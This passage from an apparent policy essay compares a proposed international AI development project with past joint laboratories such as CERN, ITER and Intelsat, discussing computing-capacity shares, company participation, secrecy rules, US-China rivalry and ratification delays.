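Private AI companies are years ahead of any public laboratory, whereas no company was building a competitor to CERN. Their home governments lose less by waiting than other governments do. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. Most other countries are in a position closer to that of CERN's founders, none of which could afford a leading laboratory alone. The United States is more like Britain, which had another telescope to turn to when ESO was being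 planned. This suggests that a group without the United States could agree sooner but would have far less computing capacity.

Brundage wants both companies and countries in the project from the start. He thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that suits their interests, and he gives the idea a low "policy readiness level". Including companies might bring in the people who know how to build advanced models, but it would also add parties that have to satisfy shareholders. None of the six organizations had such parties when governments negotiated their founding agreements.

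Secrecy is a more awkward difference, and it was one of Rabi's reasons for keeping reactors out of CERN. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information in the assessment that could help other developers. Members of a joint project would have to share that kind of information. Brundage suggests dividing the technical secrets so that no single leak could reveal them all, but admits that this might make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. Negotiators would have to settle the rules on secrecy before signature, the stage at which the six organizations lost most of their time.

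Rivalry between the United States and China need not slow the talks if one or both stay out. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the United States would refuse to include it, and leaves Taiwan out in the hope that China might join later. Abecassis and colleagues exclude both the United States and China. CERN also began without the Eastern bloc. Talks that include both rivals could be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed ITER together, and it still took almost twenty-two years to establish.

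For these reasons Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model. Satellites were commercially and strategically important, and the United States chose to share a system it could have built alone. But Forethought also lists important differences: the stakes are higher for AI, governments were more involved in developing satellites than they have been in AI, and the United States now depends more on its allies. Intelsat is also a single success, so choosing it because it was fast would repeat the mistake of judging all laboratories by CERN.

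The comparison with an AI project is weakest for the years before signature. An AI project could avoid some of the engineering work that delayed ITER and the Square Kilometre Array, but it would face disputes over secrecy and control that their founders never had. The comparison is stronger for ratification, because an AI treaty would go through the same ministries and parliaments as a treaty on telescopes. Ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention has also been slow, with at least sixteen months between signature and entry into force.
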